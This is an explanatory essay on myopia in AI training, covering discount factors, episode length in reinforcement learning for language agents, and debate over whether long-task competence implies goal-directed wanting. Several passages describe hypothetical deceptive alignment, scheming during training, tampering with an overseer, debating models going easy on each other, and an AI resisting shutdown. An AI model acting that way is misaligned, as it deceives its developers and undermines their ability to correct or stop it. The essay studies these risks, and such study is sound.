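# Training AI agents on long tasks and the pressure it puts on myopia

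## What myopia means, and three different horizons

In AI research, a myopic system is one that acts for results that come soon and gives no weight to results that come later. Some AI safety researchers have wanted systems to be myopic, because a system with no stake in next week has little reason to deceive anyone today for next week's sake, or to gather money and influence that would be useful only then. But customers want AI agents (systems that take many actions in a row, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor) to complete jobs that take hours or days, and developers train agents on jobs of that kind. Whether a useful system can still be myopic depends a good deal on what the word refers to. People apply it both to the way a developer trains a model and to the aims the model ends up with, and one can be myopic without the other.

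### Reward, discounting and how far training looks ahead

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, illustrates it with an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot's *state* is whether its battery is high or low. In each state it takes an *action*, which can be searching for cans, waiting for people to bring them, or going home to recharge. It then receives a numerical *reward* of one point for each can, or minus three if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Training adjusts the robot's *policy*, its rule for picking an action in each state, to increase total reward. When the activity divides into separate attempts, like games of chess or runs through a maze, each attempt is an *episode*, and how one ends doesn't affect how the next begins.

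"Total reward" leaves open how much a late reward should count against an early one. The usual answer is the *discounted return*:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward that comes right after the action, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0, only R₁ counts, and Sutton and Barto call the agent "myopic".

For illustration, suppose the robot collects three cans in a spell of searching and one in a spell of waiting. A search on a high battery has an even chance of running it low, and a search on a low battery has an even chance of draining it completely. With γ = 0 and a low battery, the robot compares one can for waiting with nothing for recharging and an average of nothing for searching, because the penalty for a dead battery cancels out the three cans. So it waits in that spell and every later one, collecting one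 can each time. A robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low collects an average of six cans every three spells, twice as many. Recharging becomes the better choice once γ rises above 0.4.

When γ is close to 1, small changes in it matter a lot. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps later counts half as much as the same reward now, so the *half-life* is 69 steps. An agent that earned one point at every step forever would have a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, the same as 100 steps with no discounting, which is why practitioners speak of a horizon of about 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its undiscounted value, though, and one 300 steps away for about 5%.

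| Discount factor γ | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | none: only the next reward counts |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 |
| 0.998 | 500 steps | 346 |
| 0.9997 | about 3,300 steps | 2,310 |

The last two values come from a real system. OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, a set of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2 as a team. The networks chose a move seven and a half times a second, so the half-life went from 46 seconds to five minutes. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 moves, so even at the higher setting, a reward on the last move was discounted at the first move to a quarter of one per cent of its value. The five-minute half-life was still enough for the team to give up gold early in return for control of the map later.

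A developer can also cut the return off after a fixed number of steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, contrasts this with discounting. The cut-off counts near rewards at close to full value and guarantees that rewards past the limit have no influence. A cut-off after one step is the same as γ = 0. With longer windows, the two methods differ most when distant rewards or penalties are large. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 points that lies 300 steps ahead weighs about five points now, enough to deter an agent from a gain of four. Under a cut-off at 100 steps, the penalty weighs nothing, however large it is.

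Even with a cut-off, later rewards have a small indirect influence on an action. If an action gets credit for the rewards of the next few steps, those rewards depend on the agent's next few actions, each of which was trained with a window that extends slightly further. Farquhar and colleagues think this effect is hard to predict but probably milder than that of training on the full return. The end of an episode is also a cut-off, since training credits an action only for what happens before the episode ends. If every episode is sure to end, developers can even set γ to 1, and the horizon is then whatever remains of the episode.

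### Optimisation horizon, time horizon and goal horizon

The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps after an action whose rewards count towards that action during training. The developer chooses it, and *myopic training* means training with a short one. Two other quantities are also called horizons.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a measure of AI agents' ability called the *time horizon*. It is the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so an agent that finishes in ten minutes what takes an engineer a full day has done a day-long task.

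A trained model acts to bring about certain outcomes, and its *goal horizon* is how far in the future those outcomes lie. A model with a short goal horizon has a *myopic disposition*. Of the three horizons, the goal horizon matters most for deception, but nobody can determine it from the training code or a benchmark score.

OpenAI Five had an optimisation horizon of thousands of moves. But it trained only on the game, and nothing in its training extended past the end of a match. It would also score near zero on METR's scale, because it could not do office work or write code.

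Language models show a different combination of horizons. In their first phase of training they learn to predict the next fragment of text, and each prediction is scored only on its own accuracy. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, such models still write coherent paragraphs, so a policy can stay coherent over many steps even when it was trained to optimise only one step ahead. An agent could likewise learn to finish a day-long job from a judge who scored each step separately, provided the judge favoured steps that helped finish the job. That agent would have a long time horizon and a short optimisation horizon.

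A model with a long time horizon could still have a short goal horizon. An agent that translates a large program from one programming language to another does weeks of human work, but it may have no goals that extend past the moment the tests pass. Conversely, a short task can train a model to consider effects decades away. Suppose a model writes one page of advice on managing a forest, and a rater scores the page by how the forest would probably look in forty years. The task takes an expert an hour and the episode has a single step. In a report on "scheming", in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training in order to gain power, the philosopher Carlsmith argues that both this kind of training and the more obvious route of long episodes make a model more likely to acquire goals that reach beyond the episode. A rising time horizon is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of a rising goal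 horizon.

Abram Demski's *IID vs Myopia* distinguishes kinds of myopia by how much an agent values each reward when making each decision. Under "absolute myopia", the agent values only the reward for the current decision. Under "episodic myopia", it values every reward in the current episode and none outside it. Demski warns that an episodic set-up does not by itself make an agent myopic. When episodes are independent, nothing an agent does in one can help it in another, so an agent that cares about other episodes behaves like one that doesn't. Myopia is visible only when an agent's actions could have later effects and it ignores them.

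The safety researcher Evan Hubinger draws a similar line in *AI safety via market making*, between per-step and per-episode myopia, and expects per-step myopia to be easier to check. An inspector looking inside a model for per-step myopia only needs to find out whether it plans over several steps at all. For per-episode myopia, the inspector has to establish that the planning stops at the end of the episode, which looks much harder. But people want agents on long tasks to plan over many steps, so per-step myopia is mostly unavailable for them.

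### Why short-sightedness looked safe

The worry behind the proposal is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model picks up an aim of its own during training and understands that it is being trained. It behaves as its trainers wish so that they release it without changing the aim, then pursues the aim after release. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay that Hubinger co-wrote, treats this deception as a trade in which the model gives up reward now for more reward later. A model that doesn't value later reward has no reason to make the trade.

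Other feared behaviours, such as gathering resources, also involve giving up something now for a later gain. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 essay, describes a model that avoids trying certain behaviours in training because it does not want training to reinforce them. The essay also considers two models set to debate each other, which might go easy on one another if the debates repeat.

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for *approval-directed agents* is an early form of the idea. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after thinking it over at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating, rather than choosing by its own prediction of which action will lead to the best outcome. Any foresight has to come from the overseer's judgement. In chess, the agent would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good, even when better ones are available.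 (Non-myopic approval, a later training method, turns the overseer's forecast into a reward.) The agent can still have an incentive to tamper, because tampering can raise its rating immediately. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that raises its rating by altering the overseer's brain chemistry.

### The button

The same essay uses a toy problem to show what short-sightedness would have to achieve. In every episode, an agent can press a button. Pressing it gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next, while not pressing it adds nothing in either.

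An agent that always presses nets −9 an episode in the long run, so a far-sighted agent refrains. An agent that counts only the present episode presses every time. An agent that gives the next episode a weight w presses only when 1 − 10w is above zero, so a weight of a tenth is enough to stop it. Pressing is the safe behaviour, although refraining looks more prudent. Refraining stands in for deception, because the agent gives up something now to be better off later. The essay's aim is an agent that reliably presses.

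A commenter objected that, by definition, an action in one episode cannot change the reward in the next. The reply was that the example breaks the independence of episodes on purpose, because hidden far-sightedness is visible only when one episode can affect another.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the button with an optimisation horizon of one episode. Pressing earns +1 and refraining earns 0. The −10 comes in the next episode, where training attributes it to the agent's actions there. Training therefore reinforces pressing, and the agent soon presses every time. This training is myopic, but that does not settle whether the agent has a myopic disposition, which the essay calls "myopic cognition". The agent may have no interest in later episodes, or it may care about them a great deal and press to keep training from changing it. Demski's *Partial Agency* raises the second possibility,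 that a model can give short-sighted answers throughout training while holding less short-sighted values.

An agent that values only the present may still refrain from pressing the button, which is also a problem. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways this can happen. The agent might reason that its predecessor, being a copy, decided just as it will decide. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it probably gets 0. Or the agent might not know where it is in the sequence. Suppose the −10 falls on every agent after the thousandth step. Then an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of those agents has a selfish, immediate reason not to press. The equivalent in practice is a model that cannot tell whether it is in training or in real use. An agent might also have the short-sighted goal of not pressing buttons.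 Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough by itself to show that it is safe. Hubinger and his co-author doubt that such odd goals would often arise in practice.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already run a closely related game as an experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Small learning programs played a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Defecting gained half a point at once and lost a full point on the next step. They set γ to 0, so a learner should always defect, and with a plain learning algorithm it nearly always did.

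They then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations now often learned to cooperate, sacrificing the present for the future, although γ was still 0 in every learner. Selection between learners had brought back the foresight that the discount factor was supposed to remove. Q-learning, another common algorithm, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five, even without an outer loop. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw the reward for cooperating right after it had already cooperated, and its value estimates for the two moves ended up about equal.

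These learners were tiny, the simplest having a single adjustable number, and the result does not carry over directly to large language models. It does show that a short optimisation horizon in the code can fail to produce short-sighted behaviour even in a game this simple. Krueger and colleagues mostly fixed the problem in this game by moving the learners between copies of it, so that the benefit of each sacrifice went to a different learner. The same remedy did not work well in their larger simulation, a news recommender that could shift its readers' interests.

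## How agents are trained on long tasks, and how long the episodes are

The learners in Krueger and colleagues' game had a discount factor (γ) of 0. Developers who train language-model agents on long tasks usually set γ to 1, so the final result of an episode counts in full towards its first action.

### From a task to an update

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The developer prepares an environment, here an isolated computer that holds the program's code, and a check, such as tests that pass only when the bug is gone. The model reads the task and writes its first action, which usually contains a tool call, text that other software can execute, such as a command to search the files. The environment runs the command and returns the output. The model reads the output and everything before it, then writes its next action. This repeats until the model declares the job finished or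 reaches a limit on steps or text. Then the check runs and produces a score, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The model makes several attempts at the same task. In the usual procedure, described in *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026), the training program scores each attempt relative to the group and assigns that one score to every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote during the attempt. It skips the tokens that came from the environment, since the model did not choose them.

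The update then makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and the tokens of the worse ones less probable. Zishang Jiang, Tingyun Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, write out the formula that the common methods share, the policy gradient. With a single score at the end of the episode it becomes:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (R − b) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step t, given everything it had read by then, and ∇ log π is the change to the model's parameters that raises this probability fastest. R is the final score, b is the baseline it is compared with, and E is an average over episodes. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one of the most widely used methods, takes the average score of a group of attempts as the baseline and divides R − b by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight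 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a successful attempt then gets a credit of +1.73, even if it was part of a pointless detour, and every token in a failed attempt gets −0.58.

Because the only reward is the final score R, the return for an action at step t of a T-step episode is γ^(T−t) · R. With γ = 0.99, the return for the first action of a 1,000-step episode would be less than a twenty-thousandth of the final score. With γ = 1, the return for every action is the whole score. Jiang and colleagues give γ = 1 as the typical setting for training of this kind. The first action's optimisation horizon is then the whole episode, so a developer who replaces ten-minute tasks with day-long ones lengthens that horizon without changing the training algorithm.

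Published figures for episode length are sometimes in turns and sometimes in tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two. In each turn the model writes one output, such as a tool call, and each output consists of many tokens. An episode of 40 turns with 250 tokens each has a horizon of 40 turns or 10,000 tokens.

Other developers use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the later rewards from each point in the episode. It then credits each action according to how the prediction changes after it, so credit varies from one action to the next. But when the only reward is the final score, the critic learns to predict that score, so the horizon still runs to the end of the episode.

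### Why long episodes are expensive

Giving every action the same credit does more harm as episodes get longer. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured this on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) with GRPO, and it succeeded on 77% of the tasks that a perfect player could finish in four steps or fewer, but only 54% of those that needed more than seven. Throughout training, 39 to 47% of attempts achieved at least one subgoal and then failed, and these got the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. The model also sometimes took the same action in the same situation in different attempts. At the worst point, more than 40% of these actions got positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another,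 depending on what happened later.

The baseline also becomes less useful. GRPO compares the final score with one average for the whole attempt, which amounts to an estimate of the model's chances at the start. But in a search task those chances jump after a good result and drop after a bad one. Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the fixed baseline and the model's real chances can widen sharply as they allow more turns. They also say that the variance of the outcome can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. That seems too strong for a score of 0 or 1, whose variance cannot exceed a quarter. The larger difficulty is that many actions share one score and most of them hardly affect it. If one decision in a long task raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, telling that effect apart from luck at the usual two standard errors takes about 20,000 episodes with the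 decision and 20,000 without it. If the decision raised the chance to 60%, about 200 of each would be enough.

Successes also become rarer as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, starts with the simplest model of failure, in which each step carries a small, independent chance of a fatal mistake. If that chance is 1%, an agent finishes 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. Chen and colleagues treat this model only as a starting point, because real agents often either do fine or go badly off course, and researchers cannot yet predict which. When every attempt in a group fails, all the scores are equal, so R − b is zero and the agent learns nothing.

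The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information a model can learn from pass-or-fail episodes and from predicting text. When a model learns to predict text, each token can teach it up to 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits by the end. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) A pass-or-fail episode can teach it one bit at most, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, an episode provides about 0.08 bits. Ord estimated that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote about a million tokens per task on tasks that took people about an hour and a half, which it completed half the time. Training on tasks like these would yield less than one bit per million tokens, around a millionth of what the model could learn from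 text prediction with the same computation.

The main training run in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used 259,200 episodes on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, and processed 3.47 billion tokens. If each episode was graded only as pass or fail, the grades contained at most 259,200 bits of information, or about 32 kilobytes.

Ord lists several reasons for caution. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may also learn less than the limit from text. Scores for partial success carry more than one bit. And a bit about whether the task succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of the text on the internet teaches little of value. Ord's best guess at why reinforcement learning has still worked so well is that it teaches narrow skills deeply and generalises poorly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimated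 from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in the computation a model uses while answering takes roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the data behind this estimate are thin and that training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. That seems a fair objection to the 10,000-fold figure. But the one-bit limit follows from arithmetic, and developers can get around it only by collecting more than a pass or fail from each episode.

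Long episodes also delay feedback. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a game used to train OpenAI Five could take two hours to play out. At first, the system waited for a game to end before learning from it. By then the data could be hours old and thousands of updates out of date, and the resulting updates were "often useless or destructive". The team switched to sending 34-second slices of play about once a minute, which worked because the game gave rewards throughout and a critic estimated future rewards. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), the learning signal passed back through only 16 moves at a time, about two seconds of play, while the discount factor corresponded to a horizon of 6,300 moves. An agent can therefore learn from short slices of data and still be optimised over a long horizon.

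Language agents that get one score at the end have no such stream of rewards. Under GRPO, the training program also has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by making one attempt per task and using a critic.

### When a shorter horizon does better

These costs are a reason to train with a shorter horizon than the task has, and an older result shows that doing so can produce a better agent as well as a cheaper one. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates from limited data how its world works and then plans using that estimate. They compared the discount factor that defines the agent's real objective, here γ*, with the one that it plans with, γ. With high probability, the agent's loss relative to the best possible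 policy is at most

Rmax · (γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) · √( log(2·S·A·Π / δ) / 2n )

where Rmax is the largest reward, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal for a planner using γ. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ*. The second is the cost of errors in the agent's picture of the world. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data. At γ = 0 only one policy can be optimal, the one that grabs the largest immediate reward, so there is little for bad data to distort. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be optimal in some possible world, and the planner has many ways to mistake noise for an opportunity.

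They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but it still averaged less than 0.65 with the largest data set, which had 50 ten-step samples. In a separate test, a program that planned by simulating possible futures did best at an intermediate depth, and that depth increased as the number of simulations went from 5,000 to 100,000.

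OpenAI Five trained on 180 years of play a day. Its developers took a skilled version trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training at several different horizons. Longer horizons produced versions that beat the starting version more often, up to the longest horizon tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains tapered off. The developers ran this test only on a skilled agent because they expected long-range planning only at that level. The gains from longer horizons fit the 2015 finding that the best horizon grows with the amount of data. Among recent language agents, *KLong* (2026), which trains agents to reproduce machine-learning papers, also reports higher scores for its longer-horizon variants.

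The 2015 theory covers small problems and agents that plan explicitly from an estimated model, so it applies to language models only by analogy. If the analogy holds, developers have a reason unrelated to safety to keep horizons short, but it weakens as they collect more long episodes. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that a shorter horizon may help most when an agent sees only part of its situation. That describes a software agent fairly well, since it learns what is in a file only by opening it.

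OpenAI mostly rewarded OpenAI Five for things that human players track, such as wealth and kills. In 2018, it reported that a one-against-one version rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off at a semi-professional standard, well below OpenAI's best one-against-one agent.

### Remedies from 2026

Most recent methods for training agents on long tasks try to extract more signal from each episode, but they differ in how they affect the optimisation horizon.

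Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reward milestones. Their training program detects changes that mark a completed subgoal, such as the agent picking up the right object, and splits each episode into segments at those points. An action gets more credit the closer it comes to the next milestone, with a discount of 0.95 per step, so an action ten steps before the milestone gets about 60% of the full amount. The program compares each segment only with segments from attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later mistake doesn't count against an earlier good action. On its own, this signal has an optimisation horizon that ends at the next milestone. But Wang and colleagues add it to the ordinary credit for the final outcome, with equal weight, so the horizon still reaches the end of the episode, with more weight on nearer results. The method only works where the environment shows when a subgoal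 is complete, as ALFWorld does and many office tasks do not. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on an agent with 35 billion parameters, also adds a score for partial progress, but argues that training has to optimise complete episodes so that the agent learns to recover from errors and recognise when it has finished.

Hindsight credit, the method in *From Outcomes to Actions*, gives an action more credit the more it resembles the agent's actions in successful episodes. To measure resemblance, a separate, smaller model converts each action and its context into a list of numbers, so that actions with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the standard version, this credit supplements the final score. Training on hindsight credit alone, using a fixed collection of past successes, also worked and produced an agent that was only slightly worse. In this version, an action's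 credit no longer depends on how its own episode turns out. The optimisation horizon is therefore close to a single step, and the foresight comes from the collection of past successes. This resembles non-myopic approval, with a data set in place of the overseer. The test used a model with 3 billion parameters answering questions with a search engine, a much smaller task than a day of software work.

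Yuan and colleagues change what the environment returns but keep the reward the same. Early in training, the environment sometimes adds a hint about the next action, such as telling the agent to enter the laboratory. Later, it instead adds information about the state of the world, such as which part of a circuit still has no power. The final score still determines the credit for every token, so the optimisation horizon stays the same, but the agent reaches that score more often. On tasks where the user's request lacked essential information, one model trained with the hints scored 34%, while the same model trained without them scored 41%. Yuan and colleagues suspect it learned to follow cues when it should have asked a question.

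Summarising lengthens the horizon by letting an episode continue past the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can attend to at once. In Li and colleagues' method, when the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from the summary and its last two turns. It can do this three times, so an episode can run to about four windows of text. The summaries earn credit from the final score in the same way as the model's other actions, with γ = 1. Li and colleagues found that splitting an episode this way can accidentally distort the horizon. If the training program treats each part as a separate episode and puts the final score at the end of each, early actions appear much closer to the outcome than they were. Correcting for the true distance made a difference of 3 to 4 points on both of their benchmarks.

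*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from the company Cursor, also describes rewarding a model's summaries according to the outcome. But training summaries does not require such a long horizon. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains the summariser to preserve the way the model would have continued immediately afterwards, without waiting for the final answer. The summaries improved on measures that the training did not target, and the agent reasoned better with them. A reward for brevity alone produced shorter summaries and cut accuracy by 11 points.

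The table compares each method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the final score, using the same model.

| Remedy | Effect on the optimisation horizon | Benchmark | Ordinary training → remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Still the whole episode, with more weight on results before the next milestone | ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5% → 92.9% |
| | | WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 56.8% → 75.6% |
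| Hindsight credit (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) | Still the whole episode; close to one step in the version without a final score | SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | 39.5% → 43.9% |
| | | TextCraft (a crafting game in text) | 87% → 93% |
| Richer feedback (Yuan and colleagues) | None | Average over SciWorld (virtual science experiments) and BFCL (using software tools) | 42.6% → 45.4% |
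| Summarising (Li and colleagues) | Longer, up to about four context windows | SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), 200 tasks | 62.5% → 66.4% |
| | | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 23.6% → 26.2% |

The largest gains come from the shortest tasks and the smallest model, and ALFWorld's "long" tasks are long only by the standards of text games. The gain on Terminal-Bench is about as large as the variation between test runs. Still, Li and colleagues' method also beat training with a context window twice the size and no summaries. It is the only one of the four remedies documented in the training of a large released model, the open 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, and it lengthens the horizon.

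Some developers doubt that the final score needs much supplementing as a reward. The AppWorld run in *Explore More, Drift Less* used only the outcome as reward and relied on 32 attempts per task. With eight attempts per task, the score was 16.4 points lower. The smaller run also had only a quarter as many episodes in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of trying more approaches to the same task. The paper calls separating these two effects its most important open check.

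Researchers also disagree about how much a long episode should count in an update. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a success in 14 turns and a failure in 50 turns on the same ALFWorld task. Each has one outcome, but if every turn becomes a separate training example, the failure has more than three times the influence. Li and colleagues weight every token equally, which also gives longer episodes more influence, and they lost 5 to 6 points when they switched to weighting each segment equally. Giving long failures more influence may teach an agent to finish sooner.

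### How long the disclosed episodes are

Published figures for training episodes are patchy, and they cover mainly academic work and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Source | Turns per episode | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| *AttnSR* (2026), three methods it compares | 14 to 19 on average | about 4,000 to 5,800 on average |
| *K2-Horizon* (2026), tool-use model | 13.4, rising to 19.3 | 10,700, rising to 18,300 |
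| *Explore More, Drift Less* | 42.5 on average | about 11,000 on average, after the opening prompt |
| *K2-Horizon*, another specialised model | – | 97,600 at the longest |
| Li and colleagues, larger model | – | up to about four windows of 80,000 |

*AttnSR* describes its subject as long-horizon training, but its episodes would fit on a few printed pages. *K2-Horizon*, a November 2026 report on a family of open models, shows that developers don't fully control episode length. The number of turns in the tool-use model's episodes grew by nearly half over 100 training steps, as the model learned to do more before finishing. Because the horizon is the rest of the episode, this also lengthened the horizon over which the model was optimised. For another model in the family, the longest episodes filled the 96,000-token window at every stage, and the share of episodes cut short by the limit rose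 from 14% to 22%. *KLong*'s episodes also gained turns during training, whereas those in the AppWorld run got shorter.

Few sources give episode lengths in hours, but the AppWorld run allows a rough estimate. It made 90 updates in 42 hours, or one every 28 minutes, and each update needed 2,880 finished episodes, so a typical episode lasted less than half an hour. OpenAI Five's training games were longer in clock time, at up to two hours.

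Ord noted in October 2025 that the major laboratories do not usually publish how many tokens a training episode contains. The best substitute was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model whose reasoning ran to as many as 32,000 tokens. No figure in steps, tokens or hours seems to be public for the current models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the model's training episodes as potentially very long and adds that on hard tasks the model often summarises its work several times.

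Ord estimates a million tokens for a 90-minute task, which is about three times the longest budget in the table and nearly a hundred times the average in the AppWorld run. Either the leading laboratories train on episodes far longer than any that developers have publicly described, or their models complete long tasks after training mostly on shorter ones. In the second case, the optimisation horizon could be much shorter than the tasks the models complete.

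## The argument that long tasks need goal-directed agents, and the replies

Training on short episodes would reassure people who want myopic systems only if it also kept an agent's goals short-term. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gave a reason to doubt that it would. Soares argues that an agent that can do long tasks will behave as though it has goals because the tasks require it, and that how the agent learned to do them matters much less.

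### From obstacles to wanting

Soares argues that a large engineering project takes place in a world that is big, partly hidden and full of surprises, so sooner or later something goes wrong that no plan foresaw. A more thorough plan doesn't help much. In an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under the post, Soares imagined planning a course of biological experiments in full before running any of them. The plan would need a branch for every possible result, and even if each experiment had only two possible results, thirty experiments would produce more than a billion branches. A surprising result may also force the planner to rethink the theory. A complete plan would have to include that rethinking for every possible surprise, while an agent that waits for the results only has to do it for the surprises that happen. An AI asked for a complete plan can therefore offer, at best, one that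 relies on some reasoner to respond to events as they happen.

That reasoner has to keep returning to the same target, because it would rarely get there if it took up a new aim whenever something went wrong. Soares calls this steering "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, meaning that an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a strong chess program already has some, since it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays. Soares thinks it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without having more of this kind of wanting.

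Soares adds, with admittedly less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals, warmth and friends who admire them. For most of human history, pursuing these wants led to descendants, but birth control now lets people pursue them without having children. An AI could likewise acquire a mix of aims that went along with success in training. It could then use the skills it learned on long tasks to get around obstacles to those aims, including attempts to shut it down.

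The premise about unforeseen obstacles is hard to dispute, but tasks vary a lot in how much steering they need, and Soares has since acknowledged this. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online companion to a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers whether an AI could cure diseases without a strong tendency to persist. For Alzheimer's disease their answer is "possibly", since a simple drug might be enough. They think cancer is more likely to need a persistent agent, and they have little doubt that ageing would. One commenter under the 2023 post accepted that the argument holds for planning tasks, where outside events keep interfering, but was unsure about design tasks.

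The comparison with evolution is weaker. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler points out that every ancestor of a living animal had to survive long enough to reproduce, so every ability animals have evolved to serve survival. Developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures by how well they perform on tasks, and no AI system has to survive for its successor to exist. This removes one reason to expect a drive for self-preservation. It doesn't affect the rest of Soares's argument, because developers do select for staying on target, and a system's target can differ from the intended one without any pressure to survive.

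### Knowing how to get X and wanting X

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a system can be good at answering the question "which action would lead to the most X?" without wanting X. One can tell the difference by asking the same system about Y. If it plans just as well for Y, it is skilled at working out the consequences of actions, but if its plans for Y keep favoring X, it wants X in the way that worries people.

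By late 2023, language models set up as agents already tried new approaches when something blocked them, so Christiano thought they met Soares's definition of wanting. But a user could change what such an agent pursued by typing a different instruction, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. Christiano accused Soares of using two meanings of wanting at once. If wanting means adapting to obstacles, long tasks require it almost by definition, but the conclusion that an AI with wants will undermine its overseers requires a more stubborn kind of wanting.

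Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to have stubborn wants. He thought a system that earns high reward across many kinds of situation is especially likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably accompanied reward in training. That tendency would grow with every kind of competence, so task length would have no special role. Developers who want to avoid goal-directed systems have to avoid long tasks if Soares is right. But if Christiano is right, even a model trained entirely on one-page answers could become a reward-seeker, and developers should look at what the training rewards.

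A mathematical result bears on this disagreement. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. They consider an agent that receives a goal, made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Their method offers the agent either-or goals, and its choice shows which of the two is easier to achieve. From many such choices they work out an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads to a given next state. The error is at most

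|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action has two equally likely results, and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the agent's choices reveal the probability of each result to within 0.1. Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if it is competent only at goals it can reach with its very next action, and the choices of such an agent reveal nothing about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extended the result to agents that see only part of their situation and to agents that act partly at random, though the estimates are less accurate for the partly random agents.

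So competence at long tasks does require knowledge of the world, as Soares supposed. But the agents in the theorem pursue whichever goal they are given. The proof doesn't require them to prefer any outcome of their own, which is the separation Christiano described. Some alignment researchers accept that this separation is possible but reply that nobody knows how to produce it. They think most programs that can reason about the distant future would also care about it. This is an intuition, and nobody has been able to sample such programs to test it.

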